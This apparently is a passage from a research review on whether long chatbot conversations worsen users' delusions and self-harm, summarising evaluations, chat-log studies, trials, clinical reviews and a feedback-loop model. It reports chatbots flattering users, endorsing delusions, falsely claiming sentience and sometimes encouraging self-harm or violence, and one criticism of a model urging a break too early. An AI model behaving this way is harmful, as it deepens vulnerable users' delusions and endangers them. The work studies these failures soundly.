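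Three small open models (OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B) supported the delusion to some degree in 53–61% of their replies. The larger Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 5%. In the conversations without a delusion, all the models stayed below 6%. The models recognised distress about equally often in both versions, but were much less likely to direct a delusional user towards help, by a factor of 4.5 in the worst case. According to Aquilina and colleagues, the failures were associated with how far the model had already accepted the user's premises, not with how much it sympathised with the user's feelings.

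Sixteen turns is still short, and a language model generated the fictional users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. Eighteen people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots gave the researchers their chat histories. Allan Brooks helped recruit them. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o.

The researchers selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages and replayed them to newer models. At each user message, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. GPT-5.1 then scored the reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm. The researchers did not add the new replies to the conversation, so every model received the same messages.

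To test the effect of length, Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 conversation excerpts preceded by up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation, keeping the user's final message the same. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the earlier messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them.

The self-harm excerpts behind this result came from only six people. The researchers dropped conversations that were too short to supply 350 earlier messages, so the two percentages describe somewhat different sets of conversations. To deal with this, they repeated two of their other measures on a fixed set of excerpts, but not the self-harm measure.

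They also tried to separate length from content with a statistical model:

*chance of the behaviour = a + b × (added messages ÷ 100) + c × (share of earlier chatbot replies already showing it ÷ 0.1)*

Here *b* is the effect of another 100 messages, holding constant how bad the chatbot's earlier replies were. It was about 4 percentage points for delusional behaviour and about 6 for behaviour such as expressing love or claiming a special bond. The chatbot also became about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. So length seems to have some effect apart from that of the earlier replies.

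However, this equation controls only for what the chatbot had said. The extra messages also included more from the users, who were in the middle of a delusional spiral. Moore and colleagues did not test whether adding 350 messages of ordinary conversation, such as homework help, would have the same effect. That would be the obvious comparison, and it matters for people like Raine, who began with homework.

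In this experiment, extra length had no clear effect on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. GPT-5.4 flattered users at about the same rate with or without the earlier messages, but its claims about itself and the relationship were worse with them. Sycophancy is a popular explanation for delusional spirals, but this result is some evidence against the idea that long conversations cause harm by making a chatbot more agreeable.

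Another test, Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, simulates conversations and uses a language model to grade nine kinds of behaviour. Moore and colleagues report that all the models in the test reinforced delusions, but this concerns how common the behaviour is, not whether it increases as conversations grow longer.

Even conversations about nothing alarming can shift a model. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5's stated opinions changed a lot after debate and persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more susceptible to gradual shifts as it read and did research. A model's stated opinions and its actions did not always change together. The study did not look at people in crisis, but it suggests that models can shift even when a user isn't pushing them.

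### Models that became safer

Nicholls and colleagues found that longer conversations did not make every model behave worse. One of them played a fictional user called Lee, who was depressed and withdrawn, in a conversation with GPT-5. Over 116 turns, Lee became convinced that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot took a name, claimed to be conscious and helped him document the evidence. The researchers then gave five models the same test messages with none of this conversation as context, with the first 50 turns, or with all of it, and human raters scored the replies.

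GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly and tended to get worse when given more of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well and intervened more strongly when given more of it. In some replies, they took responsibility for earlier mistakes they had not made and used the existing relationship to persuade Lee to get help. Nicholls and colleagues describe the difference as whether a model treats the earlier dialogue as "a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate".

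This is good evidence that the decline is not inevitable. But the experiment used only one conversation, which became more extreme as it grew longer, so it doesn't show whether the safer models were reacting to the length or to Lee's obvious deterioration. The second seems much more likely.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) also tested models with a conversation that became more delusional as it grew longer. Fifteen models received the same 30 messages, meant to represent one a day, from a fictional man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who gradually became psychotic. Four psychology students rated when each model began to treat his state as a mental health problem.

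Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on days 5 and 6. The two versions of GPT-5.1 followed on days 7 and 14. Six models, including GPT-4o, took at least three weeks. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. As the man got worse, those four gave him less factual information and more emotional support.

Eleven of the 15 became more cautious as the conversation went on, though by the end the warning signs in what the man said were much more obvious. Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for telling him to step away from the chatbot too early, on day 3, when he had described little more than a bad night's sleep and a worry about being watched. Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever suggested that he take a break from the chatbot, even after it had settled on a clinical view of what was happening and the chatbot had become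 part of his delusion.

The changes also differed in speed. Claude Opus 4.1 changed abruptly on day 21, while the GPT-5.1 models shifted gradually. An investigator could date the abrupt change fairly easily but would struggle to date the gradual ones.

### How well the tests match real cases

Even the longest of these tests are short compared with the conversations in the lawsuits. The conversation with Lee was about 30,000 tokens, or roughly 22,000 words, and Brooks's transcript was more than forty times as long. At the rate Raine was allegedly using ChatGPT by April, the 400 extra messages in DelusionEval would cover a day or two at most. Nobody can safely extrapolate from a few hundred messages to several months of use. The effect might keep growing, or it might level off, as the decline in Salmani and Lewis's experiment began to.

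The automated graders are another weakness. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate some of the replies, and their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the automated judge's. The clinicians agreed with each other even less, at 0.41. This is some reassurance about the automated judge, but it also means that what counts as a concerning reply is partly a matter of opinion. When the researchers replaced the Claude models that played the user and judged the replies with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. It was still the safest chatbot, but the change was large for a difference in testing method.

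OpenAI's own figures are more encouraging. It claimed that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. But in DelusionEval, GPT-5.4, a later model, failed to discourage self-harm in 30–41% of replies. These results are hard to reconcile, although the tests measure different things and a reply can meet OpenAI's rules without explicitly discouraging self-harm. DelusionEval has the advantage of using messages from real people in trouble.

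In May 2026 the company announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. It did not give the starting rate. The rate of safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, so the announcement does not show how often responses are still unsafe.

The biggest gap in this evidence is memory. Moore and colleagues tested models without it, as did Weilnhammer and colleagues, who used the developers' programming interfaces instead of the consumer apps. One result in DelusionEval suggests that this may matter. When the researchers replayed the excerpts to GPT-4o, it showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Memory and other features of the live product could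 account for some of that difference. But the researchers had deliberately chosen the most harmful excerpts, so new replies would probably have looked better in any case.

Memory could also either increase or reduce harm. It may have helped sustain Soelberg's delusion, but OpenAI points out that without a record of earlier warning signs, a request in a new conversation can look harmless when it is not. What a chatbot stores therefore matters at least as much as whether it stores anything, which is also the Raines' complaint about ChatGPT. Testing the effect of memory would require running the same conversations with it on and off, which none of these experiments did.

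## Do long conversations make users worse, or do unwell users talk longer?

According to his parents' lawyers, Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT rose sharply in the same months that he went from low mood to repeated suicide attempts. The chatbot may have made him worse. Or he may have talked to it more because he was getting worse, just as he might have written more in a diary. Or both may have happened, with distress leading to longer conversations and those conversations deepening the distress.

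Being unwell may lead people to have longer conversations instead of resulting from them, which researchers call *reverse causation*. This is a serious possibility because people with psychosis have long built new technology, such as television, into their delusions without anyone concluding that the technology causes psychosis. Something else, such as lost sleep or a drug, could also make a person both more unwell and more talkative. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, favour a provisional account in which a user's existing vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and to make things up.

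The answer affects what an investigator should recommend. If long conversations are mostly a symptom, a daily limit would remove a warning sign without treating the illness. An investigator can start a CAST analysis before the question is settled, because a sharp rise in use is feedback about the user's state whether or not it is making the user worse. But without an answer, the recommendations would be guesswork.

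### Nineteen chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about conversations that went wrong. Its lead researcher, Jared Moore, also led the DelusionEval tests. His team gathered logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, or whose relatives had reported it for them. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people whom AI has harmed emotionally, and journalists referred a few. One of the 19 had died by suicide.

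The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. One participant accounts for 31% of the messages and three account for more than half, so figures for the whole collection mostly describe a few very heavy users.

The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the messages and listed 53 behaviours to look for, then cut the list to 28. Six of these *codes* covered flattery and validation by the chatbot, such as claiming that the user's ideas had historic importance. The others covered romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, suicide and violence, and the user's isolation or diagnoses. Because there were too many messages to label by hand, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each one along with the three before it and scored how well it matched each code.

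The team checked the software against human readers on 560 messages and found 78% agreement, but half of those messages were ones the software had already picked out. In the other 280, which the team chose at random, the software flagged 49, and a majority of the readers agreed with only 19 of those. The readers found 25 matches in all, about half as many as the software flagged. The sample is small and the error varies from code to code, but the study's percentages are probably too high.

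With that caution, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Most chatbot messages contained flattery and validation, though the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another.

The figures on suicide and violence are more reliable because two researchers read every message the software flagged for those thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. In the 82 messages about harming other people, it discouraged violence 16.7% of the time and encouraged it 33.3% of the time, although one passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement.

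### What went with longer conversations

Moore and colleagues examined which behaviours were associated with long conversations. They predicted how many messages would follow each message from whether it was coded as showing a particular behaviour, adjusting for how far through the conversation it came. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The rest of the conversation was also longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, exaggerated its abilities or told users that their ideas had grand significance.

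Affectionate chatbots may well keep people talking, but someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will also talk to it for longer and draw affectionate replies from it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. The researchers write that such topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement".

The analysis also measures how long conversations lasted, not how ill users became. Nobody assessed the users at the time, and the team had no diagnoses.

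A bigger problem is that the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. That makes sense for describing delusional spirals, but without equally long logs from people who stayed well, we can't tell whether the chatbot's behaviour in these conversations was unusual. A novelist or a programmer can also exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot, and some of the replies are probably flattering too.

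In the paper, 12 of the 14 participants who supplied more than one conversation had their longest one in the first half of their history, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply talk for longer as they get worse. This is only weak evidence, because the logs are often incomplete, some people may have recovered partway through, and a person can spend more hours a day on a chatbot by starting more conversations.

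### Does the chatbot's message help predict the user's next one?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied the order of events in what appears to be nearly the same set of logs. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and built a statistical model that predicted each label from the earlier messages on both sides. They then compared this model with a version that left out the influence of the chatbot's messages on the user. The full model fitted the logs better, by far more than chance could explain. Users were more likely to endorse a delusion after the chatbot had done so, even allowing for what they had already said.

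Economists say that one thing *Granger-causes* another if the past of the first improves a forecast of the second beyond what the second's own past provides. Despite the name, this need not mean causation, since a falling barometer improves a forecast of rain but does not cause the rain.

A chatbot's reply could predict the user's next message without having influenced it. The reply depends on everything the user typed, including the tone, while the label records only yes or no. If a user is getting worse in ways the label misses, the chatbot's replies may become more extravagant before the user's label changes. In user messages, the labeling software caught about 80% of the delusions that human readers saw, and about a third of the messages it flagged were false alarms.

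Mehta and colleagues acknowledge both the labelling errors and the possibility of hidden causes. Their result is still the best evidence against the view that chatbots merely echo people who would have become deluded anyway, because if that were true, the prediction should not have improved by so much. The researchers selected the 19 people they studied because they had become deluded, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often this happens to other people.

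### What people remember

Interviews can cover what chat logs leave out, such as what else was happening in someone's life. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. Many had started with practical or creative work and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration on a theory. Several came to believe that the chatbot was alive, and some publicised their work or pursued patents. Interviewees described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

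*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), a poster on the same project, covers interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with the 15 people reached by April 2026. Explaining why the chatbot appealed to them, one participant mentioned a "midlife crisis", and another said it played on a wish for discovery, visibility and validation. These people seem to have brought something to the conversation that made them receptive, which fits the two-way account better than one in which the chatbot was the only cause.

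Long conversations could plausibly make someone worse through lost sleep. Talking to a chatbot until three in the morning can cut into sleep, and losing sleep can help bring on psychosis. But people who are becoming manic also sleep less, whether or not they are using a chatbot.

The interview participants came from an online community of people who had been through spirals, so hearing other members explain their breakdowns may have shaped how participants explained their own. The interviews also do not independently support the chat-log study, because the two projects share many participants.

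### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A randomised trial is the usual way to deal with reverse causation, because choosing by lottery who gets a treatment prevents systematic differences between the people who get it and those who do not. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run at the MIT Media Lab with OpenAI, whose staff were among the paper's authors. For four weeks, 981 adults talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day.

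The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, combining three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Participants used text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive voice. They talked about whatever they liked, about a personal question set for the day (such as what they were most grateful for), or about an impersonal one (such as how historical events had shaped technology). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and *problematic use*, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

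On average, people finished the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes, as the paper notes.

The finding that attracted most attention was that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because researchers randomly assigned the voice and topic but participants chose how long to talk. Heavy users may have differed from light users from the start, or something may have happened to them during the month. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the trial's two main preregistered questions, which were about voice and topic.

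Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's scores at the start, which largely accounts for people who talked more because they were already lonely. The adjustment can't account for changes during the study, such as when someone's marriage ended in the second week and they then became lonelier and also spent more time with ChatGPT.

The comparisons between groups are more trustworthy, but they hold conversation time constant even though the expressive voice led people to talk longer (6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for text). Text users who chose to talk for six minutes may be different sorts of people from voice users who did so more readily. Random assignment guards against such differences only when the groups are compared without adjusting for time. So the finding that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users also needs some caution.

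Participants also used the chatbot very little. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Raine allegedly averaged 3.7 hours a day in March, about forty times the trial's average, so the results reveal little about use as heavy as his. And with 981 participants, the trial was too small to detect an effect on psychosis, which almost nobody develops in a given month.

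### Longer studies, and trials where chatbots helped

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for much longer, surveying 1,182 people and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being, and that less contact with other people accounts for the link. The analysis counted the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots as having zero use, and the results held without them.

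This is better than a single survey because it compares each person with themselves. But nearly two-thirds dropped out, and the statistical correction for this depends on assumptions about why they left. Someone who had been in hospital, for example, might well not answer a follow-up survey. Two surveys a year apart also leave the order of events unclear, since a person's friendships could have collapsed before the heavy use began or after it.

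*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), an earlier survey of companion-chatbot users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had fewer friends and contacts, but the survey could not establish whether chatbots had replaced human relationships or filled an existing gap.

Some randomised trials have found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) concludes from a trial at several institutions that a purpose-built well-being chatbot can help people develop resilience and a sense of belonging. Moore and colleagues cite a trial of a therapy chatbot in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more than people on a waiting list. Clinicians or psychologists designed both chatbots for the purpose, so the trials don't show that ChatGPT is good for anyone. But they are good evidence that what a chatbot writes can affect the person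 reading it, and presumably the effect can also be bad.

Neither trial helps show whether longer conversations make users worse. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* recommends that future trials record how much people use the app and compare the app with another activity.

### What psychiatric services have recorded

Doctors see people after they become ill, but sometimes know their history. In the largest American review so far, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (October 2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 patients. All had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. Among patients with a psychotic disorder, they found 28 whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse, according to the notes. Another 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, and 28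 had delusions about AI but no record of using it.

The researchers then classified the chatbot's role in the 28 cases. In 18 it was an "amplifier" that worsened existing symptoms by validating them. In six, the AI was the subject of the delusion. It was a "catalyst" in only three, bringing on new symptoms in someone previously healthy. Most of the 28 had a psychiatric history, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital.

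This seems to support the view that the people harmed were already unwell, though 17 of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, a much higher proportion than in the other two groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of the illness may make people especially vulnerable. The high proportion could also reflect age, since these patients were younger than those with delusions about AI, and younger people may use chatbots more. Clinicians may also ask new patients more about recent habits than they ask patients they have treated for ten years.

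The study counts only what clinicians wrote down, so it almost certainly misses cases. It reports that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But the time after the release makes up more than half of the study period, and chatbot use was growing throughout, so the pattern is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it first appears. The study acknowledges that its design cannot establish causation.

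Moore and colleagues cite a similar review of Danish psychiatric notes, which identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

Individual case reports give more detail about timing, but they conflict. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when doctors diagnosed him with psychosis. During the following weeks of treatment, his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. His illness came before the long conversations, although they may still have interfered with his recovery.

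*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a case in which the long conversations came before the hospital admission. A 13-year-old girl was admitted with delusions and hallucinations, and her parents found thousands of messages from the previous three months in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had cold symptoms and a slight fever and had not slept for a week, and the doctors ordered extensive physical tests.

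Other patients' episodes had undisputed causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who had a drug-induced manic episode, during which a chatbot seemed to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. The table of published cases in the simulation study *Lost in Delusion* includes a woman who developed delusions about reviving her dead sibling through a chatbot after building up a 36-hour sleep deficit and restarting a stimulant.

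*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed a broader set of accounts, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Of these 185 accounts, 102 featured delusions and only 42 reported intensive use. That is surprisingly few if conversation length is the main cause of harm, though some people may not have mentioned intensive use.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

Journalists most often quote figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts the first two percentages into roughly 560,000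 and 1.2 million people, out of 800 million weekly users.

These figures show that many people are in trouble, which matters for deciding how much effort a company should spend on safeguards, but they don't show how ChatGPT affected those people. Among 800 million users, some would be psychotic or suicidal in any given week even if the product were harmless. To suggest a causal effect, the share of users in trouble would at least have to be higher than the share among similar people who do not use ChatGPT, and OpenAI offered no such comparison. Even a higher share could arise because distressed people turn to chatbots for company.

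Small detection errors could also distort the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its psychosis figure is seven users in every 10,000. If the detection software wrongly flagged five of every 10,000 healthy users, an error rate that would be excellent in most settings, about five of those seven would be false alarms. The software will also miss some real cases, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

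The main drawback of these figures for studying gradual harm is that each covers a single week. The same 560,000 people might show signs every week, which would suggest long-lasting illness. Alternatively, a different 560,000 might show signs each week, about 29 million over a year, which would suggest many short crises. In either case, the figures would not show whether these people were well when they started using ChatGPT.

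Bergson and colleagues say their estimate, 0.013% of mental health patients, "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07%. The comparison doesn't mean much, because the first figure is the share of patients over three years whose doctors blamed a chatbot for making psychosis worse, and the second is the share of users in one week who showed possible signs of psychosis for any reason.

### What would separate the three accounts

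| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs from people who came to harm | What each side wrote, and in what order | Whether similar conversations leave other people unharmed |
| Interviews | What else was happening, and what the user believed | Whether memory has rearranged the story |
| Trial that randomises voice or topic | Effects of voice or topic | Effects of talking for longer |
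| Repeated surveys | Whether use and well-being change together | Which changed first, if the surveys are far apart |
| Clinical notes | That a chatbot was involved in a diagnosed illness | How often, and whether the illness would have come anyway |
| Weekly shares of users | How many people may need help | Whether the product affected them |

No study on this list tests both directions of influence, and a convincing answer needs tests of both. To test whether chatbots make people worse, a company could give a random half of its users a change meant to protect them, such as a firmer response to delusions or a prompt to stop after two hours, a few months before the rest. If the only link is that unwell people talk more, the two halves should fare equally well. Mehta and colleagues rightly say that it would be unethical to steer people into delusions for an experiment, but delaying an unproven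 safeguard for some users is much easier to defend, and companies routinely release features in stages.

To test whether unwell users talk longer, researchers can look at events that make people worse for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, such as a bereavement or losing a job, and see whether their use rises afterwards. If it does, and the protective change also helps, then long conversations make users worse and being unwell makes them talk longer.

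Both tests need a measure of health that does not come from the chat log, because a person who stops mentioning suicide to a chatbot may have recovered or become more secretive. Short weekly questionnaires would be enough for mood and loneliness. Psychosis and suicide are so rare that researchers would need hospital or death records for a very large number of users, and getting those records with users' consent is probably the hardest part.

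OpenAI could help answer this question without an experiment by tracing the history of the accounts it flags and reporting whether the warning signs appeared before or after hours of use increased. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with outside researchers, including borderline cases where nothing bad happened. The borderline cases would be especially useful because they would finally show what a very long conversation looks like when the user stays well.

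## How can the user and the chatbot be modelled as one feedback loop?

Most experiments on drift hold one party's behaviour fixed and measure how the other's changes. In a real conversation, each party's output becomes the other's next input, which engineers call a closed loop. Simple arithmetic shows how months of unremarkable replies in such a loop could add up to a serious change in a person.

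### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

System dynamics, the simulation technique that analysts paired with CAST to study sailors, treats a system as a set of feedback loops. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* describes two kinds. In a reinforcing loop, a change in one quantity changes another, which pushes the first further in the same direction. For example, a rumour that a bank is in trouble leads to withdrawals, which put the bank in more trouble. Without outside interference, a reinforcing loop produces exponential growth or decline. In a balancing loop, something compares the current state with a desired one and acts to close the gap, as a thermostat does.

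Exponential growth starts slowly, and Marais and Leveson warn that people may not notice it until it is too fast to control. Delays make this worse by hiding the connection between cause and effect.

Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, used balancing and reinforcing loops to model the public water system in Ontario after a serious contamination accident there. In one balancing loop, people who fall ill suspect the water and boil it or stop drinking it, which reduces infection. Government oversight is another balancing loop. In her model, governments under pressure to save money cut oversight, and because no accident follows immediately, the pressure for further cuts grows. She concludes that accidents happen when the balancing loops are too weak to overcome whatever is degrading the safety controls.

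A person with an odd idea is usually subject to several balancing loops. Friends disagree, the idea fails a practical test, or the person gets bored with it. A chatbot that validates the idea adds a reinforcing loop, because the more strongly the person expresses it, the more validation the chatbot gives.

### A worked example

Loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance changes in one pass round the loop. The disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The following example uses invented numbers.

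A user holds a false belief with strength 1, on a scale with no upper limit. Left alone, the belief shrinks to 0.9 of its value each session, as friends and everyday life wear it down. The chatbot validates the belief in proportion *c* to its strength, and the validation adds 0.3 times its own strength to the belief. So:

*next belief = 0.9 × belief + 0.3 × (c × belief) = (0.9 + 0.3c) × belief*

The part in brackets is the loop gain. With *c* = 0.2 the gain is 0.96 and the belief fades. With *c* = 0.5 the gain is 1.05, and after 60 sessions the belief is about 18.7 times its starting strength. The belief grows only when *c* is above 1/3.

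Growth of 5% a session would be easy to miss. At that rate, the belief doubles in about 14 sessions, and more than half of the total increase comes in the last 14. The table compares some ways of changing the outcome.

| Invented scenario | Belief after 60 sessions |
|---|---|
| *c* = 0.5 throughout | 18.7 |
| *c* = 0.5, but no validation in one session | 16.0 |
| *c* = 0.5 for 30 sessions, then 0.2 | 1.3 |
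| *c* = 0.2 throughout | 0.09 |
| No validation at all | 0.002 |

Removing the chatbot's part in one session lowers the final belief by only 14%, whether in the third session or the fifty-seventh. The belief still reaches its original final level, but about three sessions later. To leave the user roughly where he started, the chatbot would have to give no validation in 19 of the 60 sessions. Holding *c* at 0.2 throughout reverses the drift without removing the chatbot's part in any session.

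### Which reply caused it?

Suppose this user does something dangerous once the belief reaches 15. With *c* = 0.5, that happens in session 56. Removing the validation from any one earlier session only delays it to session 59. An event chain links X to Y because Y would not have happened without X. By that test, no single session caused the loss, although removing the validation from every session would have prevented it.

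Dividing the blame among the sessions doesn't work either. Removing any one session would reduce the belief by 14%, so if each of the 60 sessions is credited with that reduction, together they account for 857% of the belief.

For harm of this kind, investigators should therefore ask why *c* was 0.5, not which reply caused the harm. The answer would concern how the company trained and tested the chatbot. A delay of three sessions could still save a life if a relative noticed something in the meantime.

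The example covers only the growth of a belief. A single reply could also be decisive, such as one giving the kind of information about suicide methods that Adam Raine's parents allege their son received. A CAST investigator would have to consider both gradual effects and single replies.

The gain also depends on the user. If the user falls out with his friends and the belief shrinks to 0.95 of its strength each session instead of 0.9, even the cautious chatbot with *c* = 0.2 produces a gain of 1.01. Such differences between users may partly explain why the same product leaves most people unharmed. If chatbots validate more readily as some conversations lengthen, as some of the experiments on drift suggest, *c* and the gain will rise during those conversations.

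### What memory changes

The chatbot in the example responds only to the belief as the user expresses it in the current session, so a calm session spent on recipes would weaken the belief by the same 14% as removing the chatbot's contribution.

Real chatbots have the earlier conversation in their input, and this seems to matter a great deal. Mehta and colleagues used their statistical model of delusional chat logs to estimate how strongly each party's earlier messages influenced its own later messages and the other party's. A delusional message from a user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect had a half-life of only about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on itself had a half-life of two and a half turns and accumulated. On average, the chatbot's earlier endorsements roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, while the user's earlier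 messages raised those odds by only about a quarter.

Some of that may come from the conversation's subject rather than the chatbot's consistency, since a conversation about a delusion will contain many endorsements in a row anyway. But if the estimate is roughly right, one calm message from the user does little to make the chatbot's replies calmer.

Starting a new conversation used to clear the chatbot's side of the loop. The user still remembered everything, but he had to persuade the chatbot again. Memory across conversations can remove this interruption. If the chatbot has stored the user's theory as an established fact about him, it can start a new conversation already validating the theory. If it also brings up the theory unprompted, it can undo the effect of a calm day.

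Mehta and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because their model resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation. Any effect of memory would therefore look like a fixed tendency of that user or chatbot.

### Technological folie à deux

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue that a user and a chatbot can get into a similar state by strengthening each other's beliefs, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. Two of them are psychiatric clinicians who report similar patterns among their patients in Britain.

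In their account, companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already think, so chatbots learn to agree. When a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it. Because the chatbot sounds fluent, confident and knowledgeable, the user takes this as independent confirmation and states the suspicion more firmly. The firmer statement becomes part of the chatbot's input, and the chatbot adapts to it.

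Alongside the first belief, the user comes to believe that the chatbot is a friend who understands them. Dohnány and colleagues think this makes users less sceptical of its replies and can lead them to see less of other people. In the worked example, greater trust would raise the 0.3, and isolation would raise the 0.9. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be highest for people with mental health conditions. People with psychosis, for example, tend to reach confident conclusions on little evidence, and socially anxious people may prefer a companion that never rejects them.

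They tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. The user always began by wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were at the start, and the chatbot had one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

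Paranoia in the chatbot's message predicted paranoia in the user's next message (coefficient 0.374), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's (0.450). Both coefficients control for each party's own earlier paranoia and for the pairing of characters. Influence therefore ran both ways, as a feedback loop requires.

Multiplying the two coefficients gives a gain of about 0.17, which is below 1 and suggests that an increase in the user's paranoia would come back through the chatbot at about a sixth of its original size. Whether paranoia grows overall also depends on how much of it the user and the chatbot each carry over from their own previous messages.

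The simulation also has more basic weaknesses. The researchers instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so they built in some of the amplification. GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot, and it also scored the results. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users reveal little about human minds and call many aspects of their proposal speculative. The simulation is better evidence of how GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid user than of how a paranoid person would change in response.

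### A perfectly rational user

Dohnány and colleagues use human biases to explain why the user goes along. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen to a user without these biases. Such a user, an ideal Bayesian, changes her confidence by exactly as much as the evidence justifies, given what she believes about its source.

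In the model, the user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. In fact they are, but she starts out 50% sure. Each round has four steps:

1. The user expresses an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two relevant facts. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5.
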